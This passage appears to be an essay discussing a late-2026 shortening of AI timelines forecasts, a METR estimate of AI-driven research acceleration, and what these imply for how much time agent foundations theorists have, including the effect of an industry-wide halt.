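In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines for advanced AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

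The forecasters' most important evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model. That mismatch is a good reason to take the evidence seriously, but also a reason not to put much weight on the exact dates.

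In late 2026, AI can prove hard theorems, but people apparently still have to supply most of the new concepts. The forecasts matter to agent foundations because theorists benefit most during this period, which ends when AI can invent concepts as well as the best researchers can. By then, developers may already be using it to design its successors. If Lifland and colleagues are right, theorists have about a year, and even working ten times faster would probably not be enough to finish a theory that has taken more than a decade to get this far. If AI could not invent concepts that well until 2040, say, theorists would have around 13 years, longer than the nine that MIRI's researchers expected in 2023, and much better tools than anyone had then.

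A halt would change this comparison. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If development stopped near its present level, theorists could keep using the provers of 2026 throughout the halt. MIRI could not have counted on that advantage when it began campaigning for a halt in 2024.
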